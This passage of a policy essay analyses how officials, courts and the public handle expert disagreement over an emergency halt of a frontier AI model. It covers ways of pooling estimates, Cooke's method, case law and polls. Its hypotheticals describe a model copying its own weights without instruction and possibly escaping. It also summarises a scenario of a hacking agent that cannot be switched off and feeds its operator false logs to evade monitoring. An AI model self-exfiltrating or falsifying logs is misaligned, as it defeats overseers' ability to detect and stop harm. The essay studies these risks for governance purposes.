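She may prefer to combine the estimates into a single figure. The median, the middle estimate, is 5 per cent. The mean is 13.2 per cent, because the two highest estimates pull it up. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The five odds are about 0.001, 0.010, 0.053, 0.25 and 0.667. Multiplying them together and taking the fifth root gives about 0.039, which corresponds to a probability of 3.7 per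 cent.

All three figures are above 2 per cent, so the official should order the halt whichever she prefers. The choice of method matters when the stakes are lower:

| Loss averted by a halt costing 1 | Halt if the chance is above | Experts above that | Median (5%) | Mean (13.2%) | Geometric mean of odds (3.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 3 of 5 | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| 25 | 4% | 3 of 5 | Halt | Halt | Don't halt |
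| 10 | 10% | 2 of 5 | Don't halt | Halt | Don't halt |
| 6 | 17% | 2 of 5 | Don't halt | Don't halt | Don't halt |

Doubt about whether the halt will work raises the threshold, just as lower stakes would. If the model may already have escaped, so that an order has only an even chance of preventing the disaster, the expected benefit halves and the threshold rises to 4 per cent.

Each method has a weakness that somebody could exploit. One alarmed expert who gives an estimate above 10 per cent can keep the mean above the 2 per cent needed to justify a halt, even if the other four say zero. A very confident sceptic can pull down the geometric mean. If the lowest estimate were 0.001 per cent instead of 0.1, the combined figure would drop to 1.5 per cent, too low to justify a halt, and an estimate of exactly zero would make it zero whatever the others said. The median is harder to manipulate, because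 one person can move it only as far as a neighbouring estimate. Even so, if the most alarmed expert in this example switched to zero, the median would fall to 1 per cent, which is also below the threshold.

The law or the agency should therefore choose the method for combining estimates before any alarm. Otherwise, the official can pick whichever method gives the answer she wants. The median is probably the best default for a small panel, and the full list of estimates should be attached to it.

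### A test can settle the decision without settling the argument

Suppose the laboratory repeats the test on Sunday with the network connection closed, and the model again tries to copy itself. Suppose also that the five experts agree that this result is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Each should multiply their odds of danger by ten, which brings their estimates to about 1, 9, 34, 71 and 87 per cent.

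Their estimates are now further apart in percentage points, but four of the five are above 2 per cent and the most sceptical is at about 1 per cent. If the repeat test had come out clean, and they agreed that this was ten times as likely if there was no danger, their estimates would have fallen to about 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 2.4 and 6.3 per cent. All three ways of combining them would then give less than 2 per cent, and the official could let the model run.

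The experts only have to agree on how to read the test, which is much less to ask than agreement about AI. They should agree before they see the result, because afterwards each side will be tempted to explain away an unwelcome one.

If an official can't reach five experts on a Saturday night, five chatbots would be a poor substitute, because their answers would look like a consensus but give little more information than one. In his main experiment, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The answers varied only a fifth as much as the human researchers' did. In 18 per cent of their explanations the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

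### Cooke's method

The methods so far treat all five experts as equally good. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that tests experts first. It is one of the best-known forms of expert elicitation, the structured collection of specialists' estimates.

Each expert answers test questions in his own field, often about ten or more. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. He thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below the low estimate and a 5 per cent chance that it is above the high one.

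The organiser then scores the expert on accuracy. Over 20 questions, the truth should on average fall below a perfectly calibrated expert's range once, in the lower half nine times, in the upper half nine times and above the range once. The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose results are 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores about 0.83. An expert whose results are 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores about 0.006 because the ranges were too narrow.

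The second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and may give no weight to anyone below a minimum accuracy. In practice, accuracy affects the weight much more than information does. In the example, even if the overconfident expert's information score were twice the other's, he would get only about a seventieth of the weight.

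The weights can change a decision. If the five experts on the Friday-night panel earned weights of 10, 50, 30, 10 and 0 per cent, in the order of their estimates, the weighted average would be 4 per cent instead of 13.2, and the halt would still be worthwhile. But if the expert who said 1 per cent earned nine-tenths of the weight and the one who said 5 per cent earned the rest, the average would be 1.4 per cent, and the halt would not be worthwhile.

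The evidence that weighting works is good but not overwhelming. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in 2017 and found that weighted combinations beat equally weighted ones in all but one study. But this test favored the weighted combinations, because it scored them on the same questions used to set the weights. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with some of the questions and tested them on the rest, the weighted combinations were somewhat less accurate than the equally weighted ones but gave much more informative ranges.

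### Montserrat

In July 1995 the Soufrière Hills volcano began to erupt on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean. Officials had to decide which areas to evacuate and when people could return, and the scientists advising them sometimes disagreed about what the volcano would do next. Willy Aspinall, a British specialist in natural hazards, introduced Cooke's method, apparently the first time it was used during a live volcanic crisis.

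The scientists estimated the chances of events such as an explosion or the collapse of the growing lava dome. They also answered test questions, and Aspinall used their scores to weight their estimates. Officials received a combined probability with a range around it, and decided themselves whether to evacuate.

The scientists only had to accept the procedure in advance, so none of them had to defend a joint statement they disbelieved. Once the organisers had scored the team, they could ask for new estimates as the volcano changed, without starting again. Both features would suit a panel of AI scientists, who could take the test months before any alarm.

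Better estimates did not keep everyone safe. On 25 June 1997, fast-moving flows of hot gas and rock killed 19 people, most of them in areas that officials had told people to leave. Some had gone back to tend crops or animals. Similarly, an official could estimate the probability correctly and order a halt, yet someone could keep a copy of the model running.

The method also suited the volcano better than it suits AI. Scientists had records of many other eruptions, instruments on the mountain and years to observe it. No company owned the volcano or controlled access to the data.

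### Finding test questions for AI

Cooke's method needs questions that resemble the real problem and already have answers. AI has plenty of questions about technical progress. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The answer will be available within weeks.

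Questions like this can expose a bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But someone who predicts AI progress well may be bad at judging whether an AI has escaped or a test was badly configured.

Past incidents would make better questions. An agency could keep the first night's logs from each one, give them to experts who don't know how it turned out, and ask whether the model had acted without instructions or how many machines it had reached. If there were too few real incidents, testers could stage more. The agency would need a legal right to the logs, since companies hold most of them, and it would have to find experts who hadn't read about the case in the news.

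That would test how well experts read evidence, but not how well they predict disasters, which are rare. Suppose an expert puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent at every alarm, and 20 alarms pass without one. If 5 per cent were correct each time, the chance of that run would be 36 per cent. If the true figure were 1 per cent, it would be 82 per cent. Twenty alarms could take a decade to accumulate and still wouldn't show which figure was right.

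Even the people running a good survey can misdescribe its results. The Institute once reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked experts what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match to reality, and the average answer was 23 per cent. It corrected the report after critics pointed out the error, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. An official on a Friday night would have only an hour or two to get the wording right, whereas the Institute had months.

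### Whose costs, and whose values?

The 2 per cent threshold assumes that a halt costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 50. In a real case, people would dispute both numbers. If the developer persuaded the official that a halt would cost 5 units, the threshold would rise to 10 per cent, and the median estimate of 5 per cent would no longer justify a halt. The developer knows best what a shutdown would cost its customers, but it also has an incentive to exaggerate that cost, so the agency should have its own rough figures ready for each major model.

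The loss is even harder to estimate when extinction is possible. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that even a small chance of extinction would justify large spending on prevention. If the loss were a million times the cost of a halt, the threshold would be 0.0001 per cent, and even the most sceptical of the five experts would have given an estimate a thousand times higher. Taken literally, the rule would then require the official to halt every frontier model at every alarm. That may be an argument for a general ban like the one Sanders proposes, but it doesn't help the official tell one alarm from another. For emergency orders, lawmakers could cap the loss she may assume or require evidence about the particular model.

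Estimates can also conceal value judgements. Two experts might both privately think the chance of disaster is about 3 per cent. One works in security, where people learn to plan for the worst, and says 10 per cent. The other is an academic who dislikes making claims she couldn't publish, and says 1 per cent. Neither is lying, but each has let their view of which mistake is worse influence what should be a factual estimate.

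Survey questions sometimes deliberately combine how large people think a risk is with how much risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* drew on 111 national security professionals. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), also from the institute, reports that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Someone who answers "above" may think the risk is large or may be unwilling to accept even a small one.

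An official can tell whether experts disagree about the likelihood of harm or about how much risk is acceptable by asking each for a probability of harm and, separately, whether they would halt the model. If one expert answers 1 per cent and recommends a halt, while another answers 5 per cent and opposes it, they disagree mainly about acceptable risk.

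## What courts require when experts disagree

If the developer sues, a judge must also uphold the halt, and that judge will probably know less about AI than any of the experts who disagreed. American courts handle this by asking whether the official who ordered the halt reasoned properly from the evidence she had, and they seldom ask whether she was right.

The usual test comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires federal judges to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion". In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court said a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave reasons that contradict the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. An official's decision can therefore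 fail this test even if the official was right about the danger.

### Choosing which experts to believe

The leading case on divided experts is the US Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). The Army Corps of Engineers had predicted in a study that damming Elk Creek in Oregon would have no major effect on fish production. Two state biologists disagreed in an internal memo, and opponents of the dam sued to make the Corps revise the study.

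The Corps hired two independent experts, who found serious faults in the research behind the memo, and published a formal reply. All nine justices sided with the Corps. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on "the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts", even if a judge would have found the other side more persuasive. But judges must still read the record and satisfy themselves that the agency really weighed the new information.

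In the Friday-night case, the Secretary could therefore side with two specialists against three, provided the two were qualified and she responded to the other three. She would have less time than the Corps, which first saw the memo after the lawsuit began in October 1985 and finished its reply in January. Stevens also gave the memo less weight because its authors had never sent it to the Corps. An AI specialist's dissent is more likely to count if she sends it to the Secretary before the order goes out.

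*Marsh* does little to stop a Secretary from choosing sympathetic experts, because a judge checks whether the experts are qualified and their opinions reasonable, not whether their views are typical of their field.

### Acting before there is proof

A developer will nearly always argue that nobody has proved its model dangerous. The best answer comes from a case about leaded petrol. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, under a law covering emissions that "will endanger" public health. No single study had proved that lead from exhausts was making people ill.

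In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the EPA's order 5–4. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that danger is less than actual harm and depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of great harm can be enough.

Four years later, the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. The regulator had cut the permitted level from 10 parts per million to 1, mostly because it assumed that no amount of a carcinogen is safe. Four justices, in what lawyers call the Benzene plurality, objected that the regulator had never found a significant risk at the old limit.

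The justices gave the agency latitude in how it could find a risk significant. It could use cautious assumptions and err towards overprotection, as long as reputable scientific thought supported those assumptions. The justices wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water would plainly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from benzene in petrol fumes might well be.

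A Secretary could therefore assume that a model that copied itself once will do so again, if reputable specialists support that assumption. She couldn't justify a halt merely by assuming that all frontier models are dangerous, which would repeat the regulator's shortcut. Reputable support should be easy to find, because Turing Award winners disagree about the risk of extinction from AI.

*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) shows that courts also defer to optimistic assumptions. When licensing reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that buried waste would never leak. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted this assumption because the commission had disclosed the uncertainty and made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court "must generally be at its most deferential" when reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science.

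So the same deference could protect a Secretary who looked at the Friday-night logs and left the model running. She might not even need it, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges usually can't review an agency's refusal to enforce a law. Since the FRONTIER Act only says that the Secretary "may" issue an order, courts would probably review whether she was wrong to halt a model, but hardly ever whether she was wrong not to.

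### What *Loper Bright* changed

Under a 1984 ruling called *Chevron*, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, though they may consider the agency's view.

Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the 1946 Act still requires deference on facts and policy, and that Congress can still give an agency discretion. In a 2025 case about a Utah railway, the Court repeated the "most deferential" language from *Baltimore Gas*.

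An AI halt would raise both kinds of question. Whether the model copied its weights without instruction is a question of fact, and how likely it is to do so again is roughly one too. A judge would be slow to overrule the Secretary on either. But the judge would decide independently whether help that a rival's chatbot also gives is "publicly available", or whether a danger expected in six months is "impending". The Secretary could therefore lose the case over a definition even if the judge accepted the technical evidence. Congress could reduce that risk by defining the terms more precisely, or by expressly letting the Secretary define them in a regulation before any emergency.

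### Rejecting official advice in Europe

European judges require more of officials who reject their own scientific advisers' conclusions. In December 1998 the EU's Council, which represents national governments, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. Ministers feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, but the EU's committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued.

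In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. The judges held that EU institutions may depart from a committee's opinion if they give reasons of a scientific standard at least equal to the opinion's. Officials may act before a risk is proven, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. The judges added that the committee's members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate, and that science alone was not a sufficient basis for exercising public power.

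The same rule would probably apply if the European Commission restricted an AI model against its scientific panel's advice. A politician could hardly write a reply of that quality over a weekend without help from at least one capable specialist who agreed with the restriction. It is therefore useful for a panel to give the minority's reasons along with its vote.

In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that a government may act in good faith on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists, particularly when the risk is life-threatening and imminent.

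The EU still lost. One scientist had estimated that hormone-treated meat might account for one of 110,000 expected breast cancer cases among women. But he had not studied hormone residues in meat, and the Appellate Body would not rest a ban on his opinion alone. WTO food rules don't govern AI, but the distinction between studying a specific risk and having a general opinion carries over well. An engineer who has read the model's logs is better support for a halt than a famous scientist who fears AI in general, even if the engineer is little known.

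### The 2010 drilling moratorium

The closest precedent for a lawsuit over an AI halt is probably the 2010 American ban on deepwater drilling. On 20 April an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil poured from the well for nearly three months. President Obama gave Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, 30 days to recommend safety measures. Salazar delivered a report on 27 May and the next day suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, including 33 that already had permits.

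According to the report's summary, seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed its recommendations, but the draft they saw proposed a pause only for exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. The blanket ban appeared after their review, and a notice to companies then set the depth at 500 feet. Five of the Academy's experts and three others publicly disagreed with the ban. Interior's acting inspector general later found that White House edits to the summary had created the false impression that the experts had peer-reviewed it.

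Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supply deepwater rigs, sued on 7 June. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Martin Feldman of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium with a preliminary injunction on 22 June, 25 days after it began. The government argued that the experts disputed only the recommendation, not the findings, but Feldman called this "hair-splitting".

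The reviewers' disagreement alone would not have invalidated the order. Feldman also found that the report never mentioned 500 feet and contained no analysis of the dangers at the 33 other wells. Most of the rigs there had passed inspection since the explosion. The government produced tests in which the devices meant to cut and seal a pipe had failed on three of six rigs, but he could not see how that supported a ban at 500 feet. There was also no sign that Salazar had considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new safety rules. His own memorandum was one page long. Feldman accepted that a suspension based on a rational reading of the evidence could have been justified despite the economic harm.

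Environmental lawyers criticised Judge Feldman's decision to block the moratorium on deepwater drilling. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) complained that he had not recognised the emergency at all. Feldman had asked whether all airplanes were a danger because one was. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the attorney David Guest said that it would be reasonable to ground a fleet after one 747 crashed.

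Which of them was right depended on whether the other rigs shared the fault, and nobody yet knew why the well had failed. An AI incident would raise the same doubt. A developer's two models built on the same base probably share a flaw, while a competitor's model may not, so halting every frontier model would need much more explanation than halting one.

Salazar lost in court but largely got his way. On 8 July the appeals court voted two to one against restoring the ban, because he had not shown that drilling was likely to resume in the meantime. On 12 July he replaced it with a second moratorium, based on a rig's safety equipment instead of the water's depth, and gave much fuller reasons for it. Feldman doubted that much had changed, but in late September the appeals court declined to rule on the injunction because the order it had blocked no longer existed. Salazar lifted the second ban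 in October. Feldman later held the department in contempt for issuing that ban, according to the Environmental Law Reporter, but the appeals court reversed him in 2012.

An AI developer could restart a model within minutes of winning an injunction, whereas an oil company hesitates to restart a rig that the government may soon stop again. A Secretary who issued a poorly reasoned AI order might therefore have no time to write a better one.

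Judge Feldman probably overestimated the harm from the ban. He had relied partly on forecasts of lost jobs and business from the companies that wanted it lifted. *The Gulf Deepwater Drilling Moratorium Litigation* (Drew 2010) cites a New York Times report that by late August oil-related unemployment claims were in the hundreds, not the thousands, and only 2 of the 33 rigs had left the Gulf. Drew suggests that the lawsuit may have persuaded companies to stay, which is possible but hard to test.

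### Suing over a halt under the FRONTIER Act

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives would have judges apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to final orders. They would have to wait for a final order, so none could block a halt on day 25, as Feldman did.

If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no judge will ever consider whether the evidence supported the provisional order.

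The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It doesn't clearly cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its politics. Courts are usually reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims altogether, so a developer might still get a hearing, but Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

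After a final order, the court must set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit, and the halt continues unless the judge suspends it. Judges look at the record the agency had when it decided, so the government's lawyers can't defend the order with reasons they came up with later.

That record normally includes the dissents. At the department's hearing, the Secretary might withhold a memo she had read and rejected, claiming that she hadn't relied on it. But the memo would probably come out in court a few weeks later, and her concealment of it would give the developer's lawyers their best evidence.

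Officials who give no reasons run a large risk of losing under this kind of review. Heatmap reported in September 2025 that Judge Royce Lamberth, a Reagan appointee, had lifted the Trump administration's stop-work order on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island. The government had cited national security with little detail, much as it did in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. That letter, however, rested on export law, which Congress has largely exempted from review under the 1946 Act.

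### What an order should say about dissent

The Secretary should describe the disagreement openly and explain why she is acting despite it. Suppose that in the Friday-night case the five specialists gave their estimates on Saturday, and a second laboratory repeated the test on Sunday. A final order might include a passage like this:

> Five specialists read the logs and put the chance of disaster at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 40 per cent. The two who gave the lowest figures believe that an engineer's backup script caused the model to copy itself. A second laboratory repeated the test without the script, and the model copied itself again. We consider a halt justified if the chance of disaster is above 2 per cent, because a disaster would do about 50 times as much harm as a halt. We considered cutting only the model's network access, but it has used outside accounts that we cannot fully trace. The order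 covers this model alone and ends when the developer has closed those accounts and the model passes the same test.

Under *Marsh*, the Secretary can prefer the more worried specialists because she has considered and tested the sceptics' explanation. Stating the 2 per cent threshold brings her reasoning close to that in *Ethyl* and lets a judge follow the step from evidence to order. The last three sentences give a reason for the scope and indicate that someone considered a milder measure, neither of which Feldman could find in Salazar's papers.

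Each dissenter should also approve the sentence that describes her view. A ten-minute email would have spared Salazar his most embarrassing problem. If the order changes after the experts see it, as the drilling ban did, the Secretary should ask them again or admit that they reviewed a different version.

A judge is likely to be kinder to an official who discloses expert dissents before the developer raises them. Her lawyers may object that a list of dissents shows the developer where to attack. It does, but the developer would probably find them anyway. A stronger objection is that the list takes time to write. However, a provisional order needs only a preliminary basis, so half a page would be enough for the first night, with a note of what nobody has checked yet.

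The Secretary would also have to follow any methods she had published for judging these risks. If her department had announced that it would use the median estimate, and she switched to the mean because the median was too low to justify a halt, the developer would have an excellent case.

### When a judge has to agree first

Under the draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, officials would have to persuade a federal judge before a halt began, whereas in the drilling case the companies had to show that the government had probably acted unlawfully. The judge in a halt case would weigh the experts' opinions himself unless the law required him to defer to the officials.

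The usual test for an urgent court order is poorly suited to an emergency AI halt. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. A judge who took "likely" to mean more likely than not would refuse the Friday-night halt, because even the most worried specialist first put the probability of harm at only 40 per cent. A law that gives judges the first decision should therefore state how probable the harm must be.

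A judge can accept weaker proof when he fears the consequences of ruling the other way. In 1979 the government asked Judge Robert Warren to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Physicists gave evidence on both sides about whether the information was already public. Warren sided with the government, even though American law is especially hostile to blocking publication in advance. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation". His reasoning was much like that of an official who fears failing to halt a dangerous AI more than halting a safe one. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper had published similar material.

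A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. Batt (2026), in *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom*, describes one from May that stopped construction of a data centre for Google in Pine Island, Minnesota, while a court considered the project's environmental review.

But a fast order isn't guaranteed. In April the civil rights group NAACP sued Elon Musk's xAI over gas turbines that power its data centre near Memphis. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, a judge ruled on 19 October that the case could continue, after the Justice Department had tried to end it. Six months after the NAACP sued, the court still hadn't decided whether the turbines were legal.

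Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper from October, that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully stop an AI system quickly by cutting its electricity. If private companies refused to act, the realistic option would be to seek a court order, which takes time. Even after the grid connection was cut, backup power might keep the system running, as it did for data centres that lost their connection in two recent events.

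They set aside the worst emergencies, in which officials might ignore the legal obstacles, and describe a moderately dangerous case. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for hacking and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and starts extracting payments. The original developer cannot switch it off.

The FRONTIER Act would help only partly. An order against the developer would cover adapted versions of its model and bind anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order without proving irreparable harm, and the court could not reconsider whether a final order was valid. But a judge might first have to decide whether the data centre's owner, who has no contract with the developer, was acting together with it. Colgan and colleagues seem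 to be right that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

American surveillance law offers a possible compromise on timing. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI law could similarly let the Secretary halt a model immediately and require a judge's approval within a week. The judges could have security clearances and a technical adviser on call.

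Courts would still need evidence they could trust. In the Brown scenario, the agent sends its operator false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deceive or persuade the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. Two honest experts might then disagree because one read the false logs and the other saw a victim's records. A judge should ask where each expert got the data, and whether the model could have altered it, before weighing their opinions.

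## How expert dissent affects public acceptance of a halt

A halt has legitimacy when people accept it as rightfully made, including people who think it was a mistake. A judge can uphold a halt that much of the public regards as an abuse of power. The developer would still have to obey, but angry customers would complain to Congress, and the next official might hesitate to order a halt even when the danger was plain.

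### Who decided, how they decided and how it turned out

People may accept a halt because they think the right person ordered it, because the process was fair, or because it worked. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called citizens' say in who governs them "input" legitimacy and good results "output" legitimacy. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy for the quality of the process in between.

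Disagreement among experts can damage all three. If the Secretary overrules three of the five specialists in the Friday-night case, people may doubt that she is competent to decide. If she doesn't answer their objections, the process looks arbitrary. And if nothing bad happens afterwards, reporters will quote the dissenters.

Fair treatment seems to help. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 about the law, the police and the courts, and found that their view of the authorities depended more on whether procedures seemed fair than on whether they got what they wanted. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students who could argue about a work target before it was set thought it fairest, but those who could speak only after it was final still thought it fairer than those who could not speak at all. A developer that gets a hearing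 only after the halt is in much the same position as the students who spoke after the target was final.

Peter Esaiasson and colleagues are more sceptical about the effect of fair procedures. In a large set of experiments they reported in 2019, people's willingness to accept a decision depended overwhelmingly on whether they liked it, and fair procedures added little. A fair hearing probably won't persuade a company that has lost its main product to accept a halt. Most of the public has less at stake in any one model, so fair procedures may matter more to them.

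Results also affect how people judge the original decision. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a surgeon's decision to perform an operation that killed 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the same decision as worse when they read that the patient had died.

### Experiments on dissent

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran a survey experiment in which people read about different levels of scientific certainty. Even a modest amount of dissent lowered support for environmental policy, though the drop could be small or large. The effect didn't depend on people's socioeconomic background.

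In an earlier survey by Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011), reported in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions*, Americans who thought climate scientists disagreed were less likely to support climate policy. This is only a correlation. People who dislike a policy may prefer to believe the scientists are divided.

Most later experiments instead tell people that scientists agree. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 of them in 2022, on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. The messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but shifted their own beliefs by only 0.12. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues reported a test on 10,527 people in 27 countries. Telling people about the consensus on climate change corrected their perception of it (0.47 standard deviations),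 barely changed their own beliefs (0.06), and had no direct effect on their support for public action.

These results suggest that dissent might reduce support for a halt less than Aklin and Urpelainen's title implies. But most people had made up their minds about climate change years before these experiments. Few people will already have an opinion about a model they first hear of the morning after a halt, so a split among experts could sway the public more.

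Politicisation may affect public acceptance more than disagreement among experts does. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* describes a July 2014 experiment on 1,329 Americans, in which politicising the science undermined the effect of a consensus statement on nearly all partisans. If an administration had been feuding with an AI developer, as in June 2026, even a unanimous expert panel might therefore add little public support for a halt.

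People react less badly to numerical uncertainty than to open disagreement among experts. In five experiments on 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a range around a figure reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on uncertainty the same year and found that open disagreement among scientists was the kind most likely to put people off. An official could therefore publish her specialists' estimates as a range, with reasons, before the specialists start contradicting one another in public.

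There is little direct evidence on AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while the only self-described experts who changed their estimates lowered them. The study had no comparison group, and its figures suggest that only about nine of the people new to the subject changed their estimates. It also tested the effect of arguments about risk, not of expert dissent over a decision.

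Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how expert dissent affects public acceptance of an AI halt, though one would be cheap to run. Researchers could show people the same halt order with a 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2 split among the specialists, with or without a written reply to the minority, and ask whether the official had the right to issue it.

### What the polls asked

AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 10 and 11 June, just before the government acted against Anthropic. In the poll, 86 per cent agreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." The wording leaves open who would control the switch. Given a choice of who should set and check safety standards, 62 per cent preferred the federal government and 24 per cent the companies.

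The survey company Verasight questioned 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, during the suspension. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 49 per cent chose "The government should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree", 15 per cent would give the final say to the companies, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", and 35 per cent weren't sure. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to choose the government, at 53 and 52 per cent.

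Verasight also asked about the dispute then in the news: "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" In response, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic, but 56 per cent said they didn't know enough to have an opinion.

A much larger majority, 81 per cent, supported letting the federal government block an AI system's release "if it is found to pose a risk". That figure is a poor guide to public support for a disputed halt, because the question was about a risk that had already been established, and experts would still be arguing about that. Respondents also could not answer "not sure".

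A British survey has the same difficulty. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), 88 per cent of respondents thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a product "deemed to pose a risk of serious harm". The question didn't say who would decide whether a product posed such a risk. When asked who should be most responsible for safe use, 58 per cent named an independent regulator and 58 per cent named the companies, since respondents could choose more than one.

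Support for any particular decision-maker is weaker. In March and April 2025, RAND, a research organisation, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). The most common answer was "None of the above". Most of those who chose somebody preferred an international partnership, or one between government and business, to the US government alone. These answers may not apply to a halt, because running an AI system is a different job from stopping one.

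Americans seem more willing to have experts test models than to say who should decide. Gallup found in 2025 that 72 per cent wanted independent experts to run safety tests. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), university researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, though one respondent in five trusted nobody.

Trust in government also changes with the party in power. By February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). A halt law could outlast several presidents, so its designers shouldn't rely on the present government's supporters.

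In a small experiment in Verasight's June survey, half the sample read that Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and the other half read that "a Senator" had. Support was 64 per cent with his name and 69 per cent without, a gap that chance might explain. Among Republicans, support fell from 59 per cent without his name to 48 per cent with it. A halt signed by a polarising politician would probably lose some support in the same way.

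### La Soufrière, 1976

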